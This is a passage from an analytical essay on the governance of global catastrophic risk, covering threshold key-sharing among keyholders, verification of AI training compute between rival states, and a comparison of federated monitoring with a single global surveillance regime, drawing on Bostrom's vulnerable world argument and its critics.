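Cryptography can also divide the power to open a file. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method based on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three a parabola and four a cubic curve. To split a key among seven bodies so that any four can recover it, a computer picks a random cubic curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each body a different point on the curve. Any four bodies can pool their points, redraw the curve and read off the key. Three points are consistent with every possible key, so three bodies learn nothing about it.

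How many keyholders should have to agree? Suppose that each of the seven has a 10% chance of being compromised, meaning that it would approve an abusive request, and a 10% chance of refusing a valid one. If m keyholders must agree, abuse needs at least m compromised keyholders. If each one's behaviour is independent of the others', the chance of that is

P(abuse) = Σ C(7, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁷⁻ʲ, for j from m to 7

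where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j keyholders out of seven. A valid request fails when at least 8 − m keyholders refuse, and the same formula gives the chance of that with 8 − m in place of m.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance that a valid request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

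Requiring four of the seven gives good protection against both failures. Requiring all seven makes abuse almost impossible, but it also makes more than half of valid requests fail. The test-ban treaty has this problem because any of 44 states can keep it from taking effect. Even if each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10%.

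If the 0.3% risk is the same each year and independent of earlier years, the chance of at least one abuse rises to about 24% over a century.

It also depends heavily on the keyholders being independent. If one ministry appoints all seven and can corrupt them together, they act as a single keyholder, and the chance of abuse is 10% however many keyholders the rule requires. Shared pressure can also raise the risk a lot, even when it doesn't sway every keyholder. Suppose a crisis occurs in one year out of ten and raises each keyholder's chance of giving way to 50%, while in ordinary years the chance is 5.6%. The average for each keyholder is still 10%. But in a crisis year there is a 50% chance that at least four of the seven give way, so the overall chance of abuse is about 5% a year, 18 times what it would be if the keyholders were independent.

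Choosing keyholders who are hard to pressure together therefore matters more than adding an eighth or ninth keyholder. Seven judges in seven countries would not be independent if one government supplied their security, or if they all used software with a flaw that let an intruder copy all their keys.

Keyholders can also be willing but unable to act. The internet's address system depends on a master key that staff can use only when at least three of seven trusted outsiders are present at the site with their credentials. In February 2020, a jammed lock on a safe delayed a routine session by several days.

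### Verifying AI computing across rivals

Governments could also monitor AI training through the chips it uses. The hard part is letting rivals check each other's data centres without revealing commercial or military secrets.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Much of their paper is a list of about 400 research questions, including how to monitor chips that governments have located and what else would need monitoring after a halt.

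A more technical survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Because the approaches overlap, a government that defeated one might still be caught by another.

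Inspectors could detect and check large training runs in data centres that a country has declared. The chips in such a run exchange data constantly, so a device on the cables between them could show that one was under way. The operator could also keep sealed records of the model at regular stages. Inspectors would pick some stages at random, repeat the computation on a machine both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same result. If the operator had falsified 1% of the record, 300 random checks would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

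None of this would find an undeclared data centre. To find one, governments would need chip sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informants. A small hidden cluster might not matter if it worked slowly enough. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach that limit.

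Better algorithms could make a five-year run much shorter, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient methods. Enforcing that restriction would require monitoring not only machines but also what researchers work on.

Baker and colleagues judged that many of the monitoring technologies were still unbuilt when they wrote, or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location. This could help catch smugglers but does not show what the chip is computing.

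An off switch for other countries' computers would also be a powerful weapon. Baker and colleagues say that verification needs guardrails against abuse and concentrated power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under their own preferred plan and high under an American national project to dominate AI. The four-of-seven rule, with keyholders from rival blocs, would suit any command to disable chips.

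The United States and China have agreed on very little that would need worldwide monitoring. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. Nothing the two countries announced would let either inspect the other's data centres.

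### Speed, collusion and the monitoring of individuals

Rules that require agreement slow down urgent action. If each of seven keyholders has an even chance of answering within an hour, the chance that at least four do so is 50%, and the chance that at least two do is 94%. But under the earlier assumptions, there is a 15% chance that at least two are compromised. It would be sensible to let two keyholders order something brief and reversible, such as stopping a DNA synthesiser for a day, but require four for a search or an arrest. The brief order should lapse automatically unless the others confirm it.

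Members may also collude. A government that wants a dissident's file could offer to approve its neighbour's request for another dissident's file, and both would then have the required signatures. The IAEA's presence in Brazil and Argentina suggests one remedy, which is to include an outside inspector who gains nothing from the bargain. Another is to give some keys to bodies that do not represent governments, such as courts or scientific academies, though a government can pressure those too. Publishing how often each keyholder approves another's requests would make a regular exchange of favours easier to spot.

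The best examples all monitor things rather than people, which is their most serious limit. The test-ban network can safely share its raw data with 188 governments because a seismic recording does not reveal anyone's opinions. If the same governments received recordings from Bostrom's freedom tags, a dissident's own security service would have her conversations and those of everyone she met abroad. Withholding the recordings would protect her but prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis. Anyone designing a system to monitor people has to give up some privacy or some independent checking, and encryption reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

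The volume of data would also make independent checks harder. The test-ban network transmits about 36 gigabytes a day, little enough for a small country to store and study. One freedom tag sending modest-quality video at a million bits per second would produce almost 11 gigabytes a day, so four people would generate more data than the whole network. Eight billion people would generate about 86 billion gigabytes a day. Only a few governments or companies could process that much, and the rest would have to trust them.

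Surveillance video is also harder to interpret than seismic data. Seismologists in any country can recognise an explosion from its physical signature, but a person filmed mixing liquids in a kitchen could be doing many things. Independent experts reviewing the video might reasonably disagree about whether to send the police.

Even well-designed checks can weaken over time. In his Cato Institute essay, Somin doubts that a federal structure could keep a world government within limits. Central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia, and he writes that constitutional safeguards "routinely buckle and break in the face of crises". He also describes "fair weather federalism", in which politicians defend local powers only while it suits their party. He concedes that federalism has often kept countries less centralised than they would otherwise have been.

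His warning applies strongly to a system built to prevent catastrophes, because the pressure to remove its limits would be greatest just after an attack. Expiry dates help only if politicians let powers expire. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. When it ended in 2017, a new law made several of its powers permanent. Physical limits are harder to remove in a panic. A centre that has never held the raw recordings could not get them just by changing a rule, because it would also have to take over buildings and computers in many countries.

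### Checklist for a federated system

A proposal that claims to keep independent checks should be able to answer these questions:

- *Could it monitor a material, a machine or a supplier instead of people?* If the proposal says no, it should name the attack that the narrower system would miss.
- *What happens if a host country switches off its sensors?* Sensors in other places should overlap with them, and everyone should be able to see the gap.
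- *Who outside the centre can repeat the analysis?* They need the raw data, the equipment and the money to use it. Where the data concern people, the proposal should say who may see them and how outsiders can still test the system's accuracy.
- *Who approves additions to the list of things the system looks for?* At least some of these people should come from countries or bodies that gain nothing from a longer list.
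- *What do the keyholders have in common?* The proposal should state who appoints, pays and protects each one, and whether they share software or hardware.
- *What can officials do before enough keyholders have answered?* Any such power should be reversible and should end automatically within hours or days.
- *Who can punish?* This should be a separate body from the one that detects, and the accused should have access to a court that neither controls. A world court could fill that role only if it had its own protection from capture.
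- *What does a departing member take with it?* Under the test-ban treaty a state can leave on six months' notice. A proposal should say whether the state keeps its sensors and its key.
- *Has anyone tried to defeat it?* Before the system goes live, outside teams should hide targets from it and also submit abusive requests, to see how many of each get through.

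## Comparing the risk of catastrophe with the risk of lasting capture

A single global regime should have to do better than the best combination of measures that leaves independent countries in place. It looks most attractive when the only alternative is to do nothing about weapons that could kill billions. Without such a regime, governments can still make DNA screening compulsory, inspect one another's laboratories, monitor large data centres through several independent bodies, and install air filters.

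The table below illustrates the comparison with invented yearly probabilities. "Catastrophe" means devastation on the scale Bostrom describes, and "lasting capture" means capture that continues for centuries. The last three columns add the two risks together, counting capture as half as bad as catastrophe, equally bad, or twice as bad.

| | Catastrophe | Lasting capture | Half as bad | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
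|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitoring** | 0.50% | 0.02% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| **Federated monitoring** | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **Federated monitoring that works poorly** | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **Single global regime** | 0.05% | 0.30% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

If catastrophe and lasting capture are equally bad, the single regime is better than no monitoring, with a combined risk of 0.35% a year compared with 0.52%. Someone comparing only those two options would choose the single regime. Federated monitoring is better than either, at 0.25% a year. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe or lasting capture is about 22% under federated monitoring, 30% under the single regime and 41% with no monitoring.

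The result depends on how well federated monitoring works. If it lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe only to 0.40%, the single regime wins by 0.35 to 0.45. The two options tie at 0.30%, so federated monitoring has to remove at least two-fifths of the original risk to match the single regime. An assessor should therefore look closely at which attacks the narrower measures would miss.

### How bad capture is compared with catastrophe

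Let w be the badness of lasting capture divided by the badness of catastrophe. Federated monitoring beats the single regime if

0.20 + 0.05w < 0.05 + 0.30w

which is true when w is greater than 0.6. Once w passes 1.6, the single regime is worse than no monitoring at all. Above 10, even federated monitoring is worse than none, because it adds a little capture risk of its own.

The value of w depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. Unlike extinction, an attack that killed 15% of the world's people would leave survivors who could rebuild and whose descendants could live freely. Suppose someone scores extinction at 100, lasting capture at 50 and devastation short of extinction at 10. If every catastrophe meant extinction, w would be 0.5 and the single regime would be the better choice. If only one in ten did, the average catastrophe would score 19 and w would be about 2.6, high enough to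 favor federated monitoring even if it worked poorly. A proposal that combines the probability of devastation with the badness of extinction therefore makes the single regime look much better than it is.

No expert can supply the right value of w. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) points out that people with very different values agree that extinction is bad, but agree much less about which surviving societies would be intolerable. It calls for the public to help decide which risks to accept. Public participation seems especially important here, since everyone would have to live under the system.

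### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The best evidence concerns the risk of an attack. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the forecasts were for 2028, and participants also estimated how protective measures would change the risk. These estimates are informed opinion, since too few attacks have occurred to check them against.

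*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. That chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. The increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

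Both estimates concern events far smaller than Bostrom's devastation, which would kill about 1.2 billion people, 12,000 times the survey's threshold. The table's 0.50% would be consistent with the experts' 1.5% only if one in three such epidemics grew that large. If one in a hundred did, the yearly risk of devastation from these epidemics would be 0.015%. If the whole catastrophe column were reduced in proportion and capture were counted as equal in harm to catastrophe, no monitoring would score 0.035, federated monitoring 0.056 and the single regime 0.30. Federated monitoring is the best of the three only when the yearly risk without monitoring is between about 0.05% and 0.83%.

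The capture column is mostly guesswork, because no world government has ever existed. Caplan's estimate implies a yearly chance of about 0.005% that a thousand-year totalitarian regime begins, and the table's figure for a single regime is 60 times higher. Some increase is reasonable, because Caplan was estimating the risk for a world that might never build such a system. But nobody knows how large the increase should be, and its size affects which system does better. With the other numbers unchanged and catastrophe and capture weighted equally, the single regime does better than federated monitoring if its yearly risk of capture is below 0.20%.

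Anyone who rates the risk of lasting capture above the risk of catastrophe should be able to explain how capture would happen and why it would last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not prove permanent disempowerment unless the available ways of correcting it also fail. For a single global regime, the loss of foreign refuges, courts, researchers and rival states provides much of that explanation, though revolt from within might still succeed.

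Cremer and Kemp warn that putting numbers on deeply uncertain risks can make them seem more certain than they are. The safest use of the table is to find which assumptions the answer depends on. If a proposal comes out ahead only when its author's guess about capture is accurate to within a factor of two, the calculation does not justify the proposal.

### Building a system in calm or in panic

Bostrom doubts the comparison's assumption that governments can choose a system when they need it. Countries need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up institutions, and a few reluctant governments can delay the process for decades. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The next danger might be harder to agree on, because officials may be unable to publish the details without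 helping attackers.

Surveillance raises the same problem, because a system takes years to build and an attack might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building a system early and leaving it mostly switched off, despite the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory home cameras that the authorities switched on only with a warrant. The authorities might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took office.

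Bostrom replies that building the system early might reduce the risk of totalitarianism. Well-intentioned people working in a calm period could add safeguards, and their system might forestall a worse one that frightened governments would build after an attack. He mentions that a panic might lead governments to imprison anyone judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city.

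A simple calculation shows what this reply requires. Suppose that a system begun in calm has a 10% chance of lasting capture over the next century, and one begun in panic has a 40% chance. If p is the chance of a crisis that would make governments build one anyway, starting early reduces the risk of capture only when

10% < p × 40%

so p must be above 25%. This assumes that the early system would keep its safeguards during the crisis. If politicians would remove them half the time, and so raise the risk to 40%, p would have to be above 40%. The calculation leaves out attacks that the early system might prevent, which Bostrom thinks could justify some added risk of totalitarianism. It also leaves out a danger he raises in a note, that even a well-run system might inspire other governments to build their own without the safeguards.

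The argument for acting early is much stronger for monitoring machines than for monitoring people. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines changes that could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI development later. Barnett rates a refusal by states to allow verification as reversible, the spread of AI chips to places governments cannot track as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it, so governments would have to monitor far more computers to contain such a model once it exists.

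Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now, while the chips are still concentrated in relatively few large data centres. A register of chips would be much less useful to a future tyrant than a camera in every home, and it could reduce the pressure for wider surveillance later. But the plan also limits some AI research, and one way to enforce those limits is to track researchers and interview them regularly. This would need the same protection against abuse as any other monitoring of people.

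### Critics of the vulnerable world argument

Surveillance might create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization. If so, reducing totalitarianism would also reduce their number, while expanding surveillance could start a vicious circle in which more policing produces more extremists, who then seem to justify more policing.

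He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, and even in this one, the scientist's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also developed in a democracy.

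Bostrom's own method suggests that the number of potential destroyers would have to rise a lot to matter much. If halving the number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, doubling it would add only 5 to 10 percentage points, and a tenfold increase would add 17 to 33 points. Ćirković accepts that the world could turn out to be dangerous enough to need something like the High-tech Panopticon, and offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies. He also suggests mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. That could help funders, but a detailed map would also be useful to attackers.

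Other critics also want to prevent catastrophe but think a world surveillance state would make one more likely. Its rulers would need to stay in power to do their job, which would give them reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might strengthen opponents, and develop powerful weapons for themselves. They might also use their power badly, as governments often do when they subsidise harmful industries. These critics would rather speed up research in general, so that vaccines and other defences arrive sooner after each new danger.

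Faster research would help only partly. If a vaccine would normally be invented ten years after the weapon it stops, doubling the speed of research would save five years, but it would not shorten the time it takes to build factories and vaccinate people. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance also concerns a weapon that devastates civilization by default, so it does not cover a disease that existing defences could stop.

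The objection about the rulers is harder to answer, and Bostrom concedes part of it in his notes. He says leaders with strong surveillance powers might be more likely to cause accidental devastation through foolish decisions. He also imagines rulers who could kill much of their population because an AI police force would suppress any revolt, though he expects such rulers would usually have less reason to do so. The table's 0.05% risk of catastrophe under a single regime may therefore be too low. If the regime's own weapons and mistakes added 0.10 percentage points, its total risk would be 0.45%, no better than federated monitoring that works poorly.

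Another complaint is that the paper gives the dangers too little space. It covers them mainly in one six-sentence paragraph, followed by a paragraph on benefits, though its discussion of turnkey totalitarianism adds more. Cremer and Kemp do not accept that the proposal is only a thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. He also presented the idea in a magazine article, a podcast and a TED talk with over 2.5 million views.

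Bostrom's defenders reply that he never recommends the system overall. He writes that the dangers are well known and that leaving them out does not mean they are weak. He also limits the powers he has in mind to stopping acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. That is a fair reading of the paper, but a policymaker who read only the list of implications would learn that a general defence requires "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and find nothing about capture. The paper's short treatment of the dangers does not refute Bostrom's argument, but it does mean that nobody can use the paper alone to justify building such a system.

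Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating humanity as a single group that needs protection. Somebody has to decide what threatens humanity and which emergency measures to take, and those decisions could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more drastic only as the threat grows. But somebody still has to measure the threat, and if the operators of a surveillance system do so, they can justify expanding it by reporting that the threat has grown.

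### Mistakes that outsiders can and cannot correct

People in other countries can help correct one country's bad surveillance law, but nobody would be outside a world regime to correct its mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that without competing states, the constitution of a global government could last an extremely long time, especially if AI helped keep it in place. A badly drafted rule could last just as long, even if nobody intended any harm.

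Extinction and lasting capture are both irreversible, so a general rule against irreversible mistakes cannot settle the choice between federated monitoring and a single global regime. The choice depends on which options each would leave open. Governments that start with federated monitoring can still centralize it later, but they may be unable to undo a single regime.

This difference matters even when the average risks are equal. Suppose that federated monitoring is equally likely to work well, with a total yearly risk of 0.25%, or poorly, with 0.45%. The average is 0.35%, the same as for the single regime, so neither would be safer if both choices were permanent. But governments could try federated monitoring for ten years and move to the single regime only if it worked poorly. After that, the yearly risk would be either 0.25% or 0.35%, for an average of 0.30%, compared with 0.35% if they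 had started with the single regime.

Governments could not rely on waiting for a catastrophe to learn which case they were in. At a yearly risk of either 0.20% or 0.40%, there is at least a 96% chance that ten years pass without one. They would need evidence from staged attacks, records of foiled plots and audits of abuse. Waiting could also be too dangerous, since a yearly risk of 5% under federated monitoring would mean a 40% chance of catastrophe over ten years.

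**Sunset clauses** make powers expire unless somebody renews them. The US Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Another, which let the FBI demand business records, lapsed in 2020 after politicians failed to agree on its renewal. Expiry dates can therefore work when legislators are free to disagree. If a legislature had a 90% chance of renewing a power every five years, the power would have only a 12% chance of surviving 20 renewals, but a legislature captured by the regime would renew it every time.

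The devices could be designed to stop working unless several independent bodies supplied new keys, so that controlling the legislature would not be enough to keep them running. But plotters would then know when to attack, and people would still know how to make the weapon after the expiry date. Hobson and Corry distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which can be distant and uncertain. A risk may never clearly end, so there may be no obvious moment to let the powers lapse. Expiry dates are therefore more useful for particular powers, such as searches without a warrant, than for a whole system of protection.

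Trial periods can reveal false alarms, high costs and careless officials before a system spreads, but they reveal little about the risk of capture. If that risk is 0.30% a year, the chance of capture during a five-year trial is only about 1.5%. Operators also have a reason to behave well during a regional trial, because foreign journalists and courts can still expose them. So a good result would not show how they would behave once the system covered the world. A trial also needs an end date that politicians cannot easily cancel, such as one backed by a requirement to remove the sensors and delete the recordings unless independent evaluators approve the next stage.

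A right to withdraw can work when a member keeps its own institutions. Britain still had its own parliament, courts, police and army when it left the European Union in 2020. A country that had handed its police and databases to a world authority would have far fewer institutions of its own to rely on after leaving. The right also conflicts with the purpose of a single regime, because coverage is no longer universal once a country leaves completely. But if a country cannot leave, its people have lost the main way to correct a mistake. Letting countries leave on condition that they still accept laboratory inspections would avoid this conflict, though such a system would be federated monitoring rather than a single regime.
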